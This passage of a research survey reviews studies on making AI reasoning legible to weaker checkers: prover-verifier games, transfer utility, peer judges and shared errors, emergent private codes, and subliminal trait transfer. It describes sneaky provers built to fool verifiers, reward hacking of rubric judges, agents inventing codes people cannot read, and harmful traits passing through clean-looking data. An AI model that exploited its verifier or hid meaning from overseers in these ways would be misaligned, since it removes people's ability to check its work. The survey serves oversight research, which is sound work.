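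For comparison, they trained another prover only to reach the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible. Contractors made many more errors judging these solutions than the initial model's, and took longer to judge them. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to notice errors.

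The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round, and contractors needed less time to judge them. By the end, contractors judged them about as well as they had judged the initial model's solutions, although the prover had become much more accurate. This is good evidence that training against a small model can keep solutions readable for hurried people. However, the test covered only one gap between prover and verifier, because all the helpful solutions came from training with the 1/1,000 verifier.

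Three other human results come from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people judged solutions with a limit of one minute each. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice could have raised their accuracy on later rounds and fatigue could have lowered it. The pilot supplied the plots for these findings:

- People found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds.
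- People had trouble with solutions from the prover that trained against a verifier of equal size.
- People did not judge solutions more accurately as training on the verifier's approval alone went on.

The first finding also appears in the paper's abstract, but fatigue could explain it. The evidence that making the verifier the same size as the prover harms legibility for people is weaker than the evidence that it keeps the verifier from becoming robust. The evidence about robustness does not depend on the pilot.

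Training on approval alone, with no helpful or sneaky role, generally made the verifier harder to exploit by the same method. It only sometimes made the verifier more resistant to the other two kinds of attack. Even if the pilot's null result is unreliable, nobody has shown that this simpler method helps human judges, so a developer should not choose it based on the main human test.

### Experts and harder fields

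A solution to a school problem can be hard to judge in 45 seconds because it is long, badly ordered or vague. Those faults probably make it harder for a small model to judge too, so short, explicit steps would help both readers. A mathematician with a whole afternoon faces different difficulties, such as a plausible lemma that is false in one unusual case. The experiment doesn't test whether a small model would detect such errors, or whether training would push the prover towards them.

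Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognize correct solutions less often as problems get harder, because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. In a prover-verifier game, such a verifier would penalize correct work on the problems where the prover's help is most valuable.

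Choosing a stronger verifier may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that as verifiers got better at solving problems themselves, their accuracy at checking hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. In other subjects it hardly rose. When the problems were very hard or the explainer was strong, GPT-4o was little better at helping to filter out wrong answers than a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). None of these verifiers was trained against a prover, which might have improved them. Still, a ratio of 1/1,000 that works on school mathematics may leave the verifier unable to check anything on research problems, and 1/60 may be no better.

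### The legibility tax and a separate translator

According to OpenAI, using the prover-verifier game to make a model's solutions legible improved its accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at about 60% and 80% respectively, a difference, or "legibility tax", of about 20 percentage points.

The prover in that experiment had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might exaggerate the legibility tax, and suggested that a second model could turn the first one's rough work into a readable solution. They also worried that pressure to make the reasoning itself legible might teach a model to hide its intentions.

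Kim and Lee followed this suggestion with their solver and translator. They trained the solver first and then froze it. In its "faithful" role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, and in its "sneaky" role, it had to argue for a wrong answer. They told the sneaky translator the right answer so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem.

They compared the verifier's scores within each group of translations and rewarded the faithful role as follows:

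| Faithful translator's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Different answer from the solver's | −2 |
| Same answer, score no higher than average | −2 |
| Same answer, score above average, solver right | The margin above average |
| Same answer, score above average, solver wrong | Minus that margin |

The last row discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing. It also means training still requires known answers. In theory, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness here does not require the solver to be right.

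On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the translated versions 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model.

The 22.3% is probably too low to represent the ordinary game fairly. Kim and Lee used different models from Kirchner and colleagues, changed several parts of the training and stopped after four rounds. Their ordinary prover also wrote its solution without rough work, while the translator could start from the solver's full solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of rough work may be another main cause of the tax. Giving the ordinary prover a private draft would show how much of the 35-point difference comes from separating the two jobs.

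They did not test legibility on people, and one of their samples shows why that matters. In that sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 126, then answered 168 without adding the two. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps and answered 126. A reader has to notice a missing addition to tell them apart. The early faithful translation was wordy but included the addition.

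The reward allows this because it compares only final answers. A translator can drop or replace the solver's steps without losing reward, as long as the answer stays the same and the verifier approves.

Kim and Lee also used a much narrower gap. Their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and their translator 7 billion, a ratio of about 1/5. In a preliminary trial with a verifier of 0.5 billion, a ratio of 1/14, they saw little improvement in legibility. Kirchner and colleagues got good results at 1/1,000, though their ratio measures training compute rather than parameters, so the two experiments are not exactly comparable. The smaller verifier probably helped less because a model of half a billion parameters is weak in absolute terms, whatever the size of its prover.

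### Code and tasks without known answers

Code suits prover-verifier training because tests can label solutions automatically. Hammond and Adam-Day took programming problems with correct programs and inserted bugs into some of the programs, usually by changing only about seven characters. GPT-4o models acted as provers and exchanged messages about each program with the verifier, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which had to decide whether the program was correct. The provers and the verifier all learned over eight rounds. In the best versions, the verifier could ask questions and was about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. A single message from the prover helped less. Hammond and Adam-Day did not test the messages on people, and they warn that training provers to persuade a weaker model could also make them better at manipulating people.

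The players can also settle into behavior that is easy for both but useless. *V₁* (2026) trained solving and verifying together on programming problems. Without a safeguard, the verifier hedged by scoring every solution near 0.5. The designers therefore rewarded it only for scores within 0.2 of the correct value. In another failure, the solver wrote obviously wrong programs because the verifier earned high rewards for rejecting them.

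Many tasks have neither tests nor answer keys. For mathematical proofs, a formal checker can supply the missing labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label each step in 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained verifiers on those labels. On four of five tests, these verifiers beat others trained on a well-known set of human labels. But the wrong steps all came from one model's mistakes, so a prover that learns to make different mistakes might get past these verifiers.

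In medicine and science, developers often grade answers with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and a model acts as the verifier, deciding which points an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such verifiers. The weaker agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time and the stronger 92%. During training with the weaker verifier, that verifier's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger verifier reduced this exploitation but did not end it.

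Another approach trains the judge alongside the model, using only a collection of good answers. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) found that larger judges gave more informative rewards and that longer joint training helped. In a biomedical test, a frozen judge gave steadily higher rewards while the model's outputs collapsed into a narrow, off-topic template. With a judge that kept learning, the outputs stayed varied and on topic. The two judges were different models, so freezing may not explain all of the difference.

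The studies of rubrics and reference answers favour strong verifiers because they aim to improve answers. They do not test whether a weaker reader can follow the result. A developer who needs both could use a strong verifier to judge correctness and a weaker one to judge legibility. Kim and Lee divided the work in roughly this way, but used an answer key instead of a strong verifier.

### Finding a workable gap on a new task

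Hammond and Adam-Day also varied the verifier's size on a puzzle that involves deciding whether two networks of points have the same structure. A prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the puzzle alone but could learn to solve it with help. This suggests choosing a verifier by how well it can do the task, with its size as a first guess.

A developer can try verifiers of several sizes and measure each one's accuracy twice, first with only the problem and a proposed answer, then with the full solution as well. If accuracy is close to chance both times, the verifier is too weak to check the work. If accuracy is already high without the solution, the verifier doesn't need to read it, so its approval gives the prover little reason to write clearly. The useful verifiers are those whose accuracy rises most when they see the solution.

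Among the candidate verifiers, the larger ones will probably be harder to exploit. Each size needs its own tuning before a comparison is fair. The developer should then give solutions from the best few provers to the people who will use them, in random order and with a realistic time limit. This test is needed because training against the verifier that is hardest to fool may not produce the solutions those people judge best.

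## Rewarding reasoning that a weaker model can use

A developer can give a weaker model part of a solution and test whether it can complete it, rather than asking it to judge the solution as in a prover-verifier game. The developer needs only an answer key to score the result. A solution that skips essential steps should score badly, because the weaker model cannot supply them itself. But, as in any reproduction test, the weaker model may also succeed because the solution reveals the answer.

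### Measuring transfer utility

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* calculates transfer utility as follows:

1. Take a problem that the strong model solved correctly and split its chain of thought into sentences.
2. Give a weak model the problem and the first three sentences, and let it continue to an answer. Repeat with the first six sentences, the first nine, and so on up to the whole text.
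3. Record whether each answer is right, and group the results by how much of the reasoning the weak model saw, in steps of 2%.
4. Average over the solutions and the weak models to get μ(x), the weak models' accuracy after seeing the first x% of the reasoning.

The score is the average height of that curve:

transfer utility = [μ(2) + μ(4) + … + μ(100)] / 50

Here are three invented solutions, with five cutting points instead of fifty. The figures are the weak model's accuracy.

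| Solution | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves key steps until late | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Supplies steps steadily | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| States the answer early | 10% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The last solution scores highest, although it may explain the least. The researchers therefore added a second measure, which is low when the weak model's first successes cluster at the same point in the text. Longer reasoning strongly tended to score lower on this measure (a rank correlation of −0.91, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings), so a low value may only reflect the text's length.

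### Accurate models and usable reasoning

The researchers collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models answering questions in competition mathematics, graduate science and logic, the last taken from the US law school admission test. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Across the 36 combinations of model and subject, accuracy and transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39.

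That is weak evidence of a trade-off. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both among the four most accurate models at 70%, ranked first and third for transfer utility. The paper reports a narrow range for the correlation (−0.42 to −0.36), but it calculated that range by resampling only the solutions, so a different dozen models could easily give a different figure.

Reasoning length correlated more strongly with transfer utility, at +0.68. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens (pieces of words) and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. A developer who rewards short reasoning to save money may be removing steps that a weaker reader needs. Training with an ordinary reward model, which predicts the responses people prefer, is unlikely to restore those steps, because scores from two such reward models had almost no relation to transfer utility on problems that all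 12 models had solved.

Some of the apparent help came from solutions that gave the answer early. In mathematics, the correct answer typically first appeared 87% of the way through, but in about 16% of solutions it appeared in the first half. When the researchers dropped every fragment that contained the answer, Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science, and OpenReasoning-32B ranked first in all three subjects. Part of Kimi-K2's fall may be an artefact of this filtering, which leaves a model that answers early with only its earliest and least helpful fragments.

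### Using a step and checking it

A weak model that can build on a piece of reasoning might also be better at finding errors in it. To test this, the researchers asked three weak models, including one with 7 billion parameters, whether whole solutions were correct. Some of the wrong solutions were the strong models' own mistakes, and others were correct solutions in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error and carried it through to the end.

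In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini was more precise on reasoning from models with higher transfer utility, meaning that a larger share of its objections were justified. The rank correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. These figures reflect only the order of the models, and precision on planted errors ranged only from 86% to 100%. The models differed more on natural errors, where Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi-K2's wrong solutions but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

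The smallest monitor, Llama-3.2-1B, however, did worse than guessing at detecting planted errors in mathematics, and it caught fewer of them in reasoning from models with high transfer utility. A reader strong enough to continue a solution can evidently still be too weak to check it.

On the science questions, no link between transfer utility and the monitors' performance remained after controlling for length. The correlation with Phi-3-Mini's precision on planted errors fell from 0.77 to −0.09. All three monitors were 51–57% accurate, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

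The likely reason is that clearer steps cannot replace missing facts. A reader who doubts that 3 × 9 = 27 can work it out again, but a chemistry solution may depend on whether sodium borohydride reduces esters, which it normally doesn't. Someone who has never learned this can follow the sentence and use it in the next step, but would accept the opposite claim just as readily. Breaking the argument into smaller steps won't help, because the reader can't derive the fact and needs a textbook or another reader who knows chemistry.

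Using a fact is much easier than checking it. Alone, the two weak models answered about a quarter of the science questions correctly, as they would by guessing. With fragments of a strong model's correct reasoning, they averaged between 47% and 67%, depending on which model wrote the reasoning. But Phi-3-Mini caught none of Kimi-K2's own mistakes in science and 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 35% of GPT-OSS-20B's. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 ranked second and third for transfer utility in science. They also wrote at length, which may be why their errors were harder to find. A developer who picked an explainer for its transfer utility in science could end up with one whose mistakes the reader almost never notices.

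### Training on the receiver's success

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, made a weaker model's success part of the reward. They trained a generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 3,000 of the harder problems from a mathematics collection. The receiver was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which stayed fixed. For each solution, they picked a random cutting point between 30% and 90% of the way through, gave the receiver everything before it and let the receiver finish once. The reward was

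R = 0.1·A + 1.0·T + F

where A is 1 if the generator's own answer is right, T is 1 if the receiver's answer is right, and F is a small adjustment for correct formatting. Ignoring F, the generator earns 1.1 if both answers are right, 1.0 if only the receiver's is right and 0.1 if only its own is right. Nearly all of the incentive is to help the receiver.

The formula does not subtract the receiver's chance of solving the problem without help. This omission matters less than it might seem because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem, and the receiver's unaided chance is the same for all eight.

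The table gives the generator's average accuracy when it solves problems alone.

| Test | Before training | Trained on correctness only | With the transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition) | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| MATH-500 (mixed difficulty) | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |

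The largest gain over ordinary training is 3.2 points on AIME, which is about one extra problem because the test has only 30. The gains are small but all in the same direction. Running the receiver added only about 7% to the computation in each training step, and the generator matched the best MATH-500 accuracy of ordinary training with less than half the total computation.

In the prover-verifier game, training for legibility lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Here the generator became more accurate, perhaps because T gives it information about the middle of a solution as well as the end. But Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues trained with a smaller Llama as the receiver, scored 45.0% on MATH-500, compared with 50.0% after ordinary training, and only its majority answer over many attempts improved.

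### Changing the receiver

Lee and colleagues also trained the Qwen generator with different receivers and compared the results on MATH-500.

| Receiver | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of the majority answer from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (correctness only) | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 74.0% | 82.0% |

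Lee and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on a large receiver, and this holds for the two Qwen models. But the Llama receiver, which is about as large as the bigger Qwen, made the generator less accurate than having no receiver. The Llama may be worse at mathematics, so that it often fails even after a good start. Or the Qwen receivers may reason similarly to the generator, which would make its reasoning easier for them to continue.

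The transfer-utility measurements give some evidence of shared habits. When the researchers used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen as the reader, reasoning from Qwen-based models moved up an average of two places in mathematics. But shared habits cannot be enough for success, or the Llama generator would have done better with its Llama receiver.

The choice of receiver also limits what we can conclude about legibility from the experiment. The trained generator's fragments helped a reader more at every cutting point from 10% to 90%, but that reader was the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had supplied the rewards. A model from another family might gain less, and nobody tested the fragments on people.

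### Hints, giveaways and controls

The transfer reward is the same whether a fragment supplies a missing step or the final answer. A generator that states its answer in the first 30% of every solution will pass it to the receiver wherever the cut falls. Lee and colleagues report no check for this. Stating answers early would not by itself make the generator better at solving problems, so their accuracy gains probably reflect some improvement in its reasoning. But the gains are not evidence that a reader gets steps instead of answers.

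In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They divided the reasoning of three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models more and more of it. In one condition, the weaker model had to answer immediately, so it could use little beyond what the text contained. In the other, it could continue reasoning before answering.

When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer, but when they could continue, 88.1% came before that point. Cheng and colleagues then removed problems that the weaker models could solve anyway and examined 494 fragments that had led to success before the answer appeared. About half offered a useful approach, such as a suitable equation, and about half offered concrete intermediate results, so partial reasoning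 can help a weaker model.

When given the complete reasoning, the weaker models almost matched the stronger models' accuracy on AIME, but on this kind of problem that mostly shows they can copy from a complete solution.

On multiple-choice questions that depend on knowledge, by contrast, some weaker models did better than others before seeing any reasoning, and their ranking changed little as they saw more. In 64.4% of cases, the first correct immediate answer came before the reasoning had stated the answer. Much of that success therefore comes from the weaker models' own knowledge rather than from the explanation.

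A developer can check for each of these causes separately:

| What may have raised the reader's success | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| The answer appears early | Drop fragments that contain it, and compare immediate answers with continued reasoning |
| The reader could already solve the problem | Subtract the reader's success without the fragment |
| The fragment is longer | Compare fragments of equal length |
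| The reader shares the writer's habits | Repeat the test with a reader from another model family |
| The reader accepts whatever it reads | Give it wrong reasoning and see whether it recovers |

A search for the exact answer will miss some giveaways. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* used a detector in mathematics that found only 74% of the places where a person saw the answer. A search for "101" would also miss a strong hint, such as "the answer is the smallest prime above 100".

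In the same study, wrong chains of thought lowered the weak models' average accuracy by 33 points, so these models are easily misled. But they recovered more often when the wrong reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. If high transfer utility came only from answers that were easy to copy, they should have recovered less often.

### Models that predict how much a fragment helps

Running several weak models on every fragment takes a lot of compute. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) did it once, on fragments from 20,000 mathematics solutions, and then trained another model to predict the reproduction gain from each fragment when small models read it.

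Six of these students each tried every problem eight times with the fragment and eight times without. If a student succeeds twice without the fragment and five times with it, the gain is 3/8, or 37.5 percentage points. A fragment that misleads the student has a negative gain.

They cut off the final answers and compared fragments of nearly equal length from different solutions, so the predictor could not rely on length alone. These steps address three of the problems in the table above, but an answer stated in the middle of a solution could still reach the predictor.

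They then used the predictor to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding each segment that raised the predicted gain. With no reward for correct final answers, the model averaged 57.2% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training on correctness. With both rewards, it averaged 58.1%.

Two rival scoring models, one that judged whether each step was correct and one that estimated the chance of eventual success, did much worse as the only reward. With either one, the model in training learned to write longer responses that earned high scores while its accuracy fell, ending below 49%. The step-judging model was trained on different data, which could also explain its worse result. The other was trained on the same pool of fragments, so the measure of gain is a more likely reason for that difference.

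The choice of students still mattered. The six agreed closely on how the gain changed over the course of a solution, but only moderately on individual fragments. Students with similar unaided abilities agreed more. A hint that helps a weak student can be useless to one who had already thought of it. The predictor became better at choosing among a weaker model's solutions when the researchers gave most of the weight to the weakest students, and better at choosing among a stronger model's solutions when they gave it to the strongest. A developer who knows the final reader should choose students whose ability is similar to that reader's.

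### Reasoning that teaches models and reasoning that people like

Weaker models can also learn from a stronger model's reasoning through distillation, in which a developer trains the student to imitate examples of it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps students in this way with what people find easy to read. The questions asked which of a person's listed jobs or memberships overlapped in time. The researchers trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of reasoning:

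- DeepSeek-R1's original chains of thought
- summaries of those chains
- explanations written afterwards from those chains
- short, correct reasoning from a simple program, which named the type of overlap and quoted the relevant fact

Three of the four student models were most accurate when trained on R1's original reasoning, but people rated that reasoning the least interpretable. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.3 to 3.5 on questions about how well people could follow, anticipate and trust it, while the program's reasoning averaged 4.6 to 4.9. Students trained on the program's reasoning were less accurate than those trained on R1's summaries or explanations.

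The paper's experiment almost certainly had 100 participants, in four groups of 25. The abstract and the description of the experiment give those numbers, but the introduction gives 125 participants in five groups. Four groups fit the four kinds of reasoning, and a longer paper on the same experiment, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), gives 100 throughout.

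That longer paper also shows that a student can learn from incorrect reasoning. The researchers trained models on correct answers paired with deliberately incorrect reasoning. Asked to name a man's other employer in 1965–66, one of these models cited a job he had held in 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia", where he worked from 1964 to 1975. On this set of questions, Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9% accuracy after training on incorrect reasoning and 52.9% after training on correct reasoning. Correct reasoning did better on another set, so errors do not reliably help. But a student's success after training is poor evidence that the reasoning it imitated was sound.

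A student trained by distillation can learn the format and the answers while ignoring the argument, whereas a student in the transfer tests must build on a fragment immediately after reading it. The low ratings for R1 therefore do not show that people would dislike reasoning with high transfer utility, though R1 did rank third on that measure.

The ratings also don't show whether people could have found a mistake. Each participant read five examples of one kind of reasoning and reported how clear it seemed, but nobody had to tell sound reasoning from flawed. To test that, researchers would need to plant errors in all four kinds and count how many of them people catch. R1's long, tiring text might well come last again, but the short, tidy reasoning could also do badly if readers trust it without checking.

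## Using a peer or a copy of the explainer as the audience

A weaker reader may be unable to check the explanations that most need checking, as happened with the small models on science questions. A developer can instead choose a peer (a model about as capable as the explainer) or a second copy of the explainer. Such a reader knows roughly what the explainer knows and can follow the same long arguments.

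Using a copy of the explainer as the audience also costs little, because the developer doesn't have to train another model. More capable models tend to be better judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The accuracy of a judged model affected its score about twice as strongly when the judge was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters as when it was one with 7 billion.

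A copy of the explainer can work well as the audience, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, whose prover and verifier came from the same model. However, Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool.

### Shared errors

Models trained on similar text by similar methods tend to make similar mistakes. A verifier that checks an answer by solving the problem itself will therefore accept a wrong answer that it would have given too.

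The reader's accuracy does not reveal this problem. Suppose an explainer and two possible readers each get 80 of 100 problems right. If the first reader's errors are unrelated to the explainer's, it will also miss about 4 of the 20 problems the explainer got wrong. The second reader might miss 16 of them, and if it gives the same wrong answers as the explainer, it will approve all 16.

A measure called error consistency separates the two readers:

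error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of problems that both models get right or both get wrong. Two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of problems (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The first reader agrees with the explainer on 68% and scores 0, while the second agrees on 92% and scores 0.75. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This suits the choice of an audience because a reader that makes a different mistake may still object.

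In one study, nine AI judges assessed whether answers to 8,707 hard questions were right, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

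Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so today's leading models may differ. If the trend has continued, using another company's model as the reader protects less against shared errors than it used to.

### Whether models favour their own answers

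Several studies have reported that a model choosing between two answers tends to pick its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that most of this effect has another cause. A judge whose own answer is the worse one has already failed the question, so it may be close to guessing. The researchers replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer.

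Across four earlier experiments, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own inferior answers 33.5% of the time but favoured other models' inferior answers even more often. Some bias remained on a test of general helpfulness, where Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points. Among six Qwen2.5 models on that test, the three smallest had no remaining bias, while the largest favoured its own by 11.9 points.

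The uncorrected figure matters more for choosing an audience, because a judge that picks its own inferior answer a third of the time is a poor check on a copy of itself, whatever the reason. The control also counts shared errors as ordinary uncertainty, as when a judge prefers another model's wrong answer because the judge makes the same mistake.

### Agreement without truth

Agreement among several models is weak evidence that an answer is right if the models have all read the same explanation. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave five reasoning models 100 questions that required a medical calculation from a patient's notes. They took one model's reasoning, removed any statement of the answer and gave the rest to the other models as if it were their own. Agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%.

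Accuracy changed much less. The models averaged 32% with their own reasoning and between 23% and 40% with shared reasoning, depending on its source. When agreement was 66%, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer in at least 26% of comparisons, because they could have agreed on a right answer in at most 40%. At least three of the five models come from the Qwen family, which may have made agreement more likely.

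Capable models also followed bad reasoning from weaker ones. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It evidently built on the smaller model's reasoning without checking it well.

Rewarding an explainer for agreement among the models that read its reasoning would be risky, because agreement can rise without accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on medical questions by reinforcement learning, with correctness as the reward. Afterwards, other models that received its reasoning agreed with one another 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a small Llama model, both agreement and accuracy rose.

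Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computing or healthcare to rate reasoning for clarity, ease of following and confidence in having understood it. Reasoning that produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, and agreement tracked the ratings better than accuracy did. But the trend rests on only four sources of reasoning, and many participants lacked the expertise to do the calculations, so they rated explanations they had not used. The result suggests that peer models and people like similar text, but it does not show that either group can tell when the text is wrong.

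How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth found that Llama 3's reasoning predicted its own answers somewhat better than it predicted other models' answers. When they repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor instead of GPT-5-mini, the gain for Llama 3's own answers fell from 24.0 points to 17.9.

### Private codes

Two systems can earn reward for understanding each other without anyone else understanding them. Researchers study this with referential games. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019), a speaker sees one of 32 coloured shapes and sends two letters from an alphabet of eight. A listener sees five shapes, and both models earn a point if the listener picks the one the speaker saw. The letters mean nothing at first, but "aa" might come to mean a red circle and "ab" a black square. The code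 works as long as both models use it.

Models that start with ordinary language can also drift away from it. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found this drift when training rewarded only success at a task. The models kept English syntax and conveyed the intended meaning best when training also favoured sentences that were fluent and matched a picture.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured how much language drift reduces people's understanding. Their speaker had to describe one of two similar pictures so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker that invented its own language succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained with, but only 50% of the time with people, the rate expected from guessing.

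Two models can develop private meanings for ordinary English sentences. In another of their experiments, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written, so checking the captions for strange language would have found nothing. As the researchers let training change more of the two models, the speaker's success with its partner rose from 88% to 96%, while its success with people fell from 92% to 88%. Once, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both pictures. The listener still picked the right one, so the caption must have carried extra information for it, perhaps the colour of the hat.

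Current language models can develop codes without further training. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents treat a fictional alien. One agent saw the symptoms and the other had the instructions, and every character they sent used up time. With a budget of 2,000 characters, the agents kept to English. With 150 characters and a chance to confer between rounds, agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 often invented terse codes that people could not understand. A developer who rewards brevity between peers should expect some pressure toward such codes. The agents may not need to confer, since *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that similar models can develop such codes independently when asked to be efficient.

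### Explaining a model's internals to another model

Researchers also use models as the audience for explanations of what happens inside a network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 some text and how strongly one neuron, a small unit in the older model GPT-2 XL, responded to each word. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's responses to other text. The researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real responses. Of about 307,000 neurons, just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

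In that experiment, the explainer did not train on the score. A stricter design would train two models together, one to describe an internal state in words and the other to reconstruct the state from those words alone. The description would then have to carry information about the state, but only the second model would have to understand it. For example, if the state represents "the user is probably a child", the models might settle on the phrase "the user likes short answers" to describe it. The reconstruction could be perfect even though a safety researcher would read a plausible but false account. The score would not detect this problem because it doesn't depend on what the words mean to a person.

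### Traits that pass between copies

A copy that trains on the explainer's text can pick up more than the text appears to contain, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, they told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

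This also happens with explanations. In a second experiment, the teacher was a model with harmful tendencies, and the researchers kept only correct mathematical reasoning that showed no visible sign of those tendencies. After the copy was trained on this reasoning, about 8% of its answers to neutral questions were harmful, including some that endorsed eliminating humanity, compared with less than 1% for control models.

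Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose two models start from the same parameters and one then changes slightly. If the second model takes a small training step towards imitating the first, on any data, that step almost always moves it in the same direction as the first model's change, and never in the opposite direction. In their tests with language models, traits passed only between models of the same or closely matched origin. Placing the data in a model's prompt had no effect, so a copy that only reads explanations, without being trained on them, is not exposed to this danger.

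Later work has mostly confirmed that a shared origin matters, though it is not strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats led another Qwen model to name the cat in 57–80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that unrelated answers could transfer skill at counting letters to a model of the same origin, but not to one of a different origin.

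*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports weak transfer even between models with different designs. It also cites two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which is closer to an explanation than a list of numbers is.

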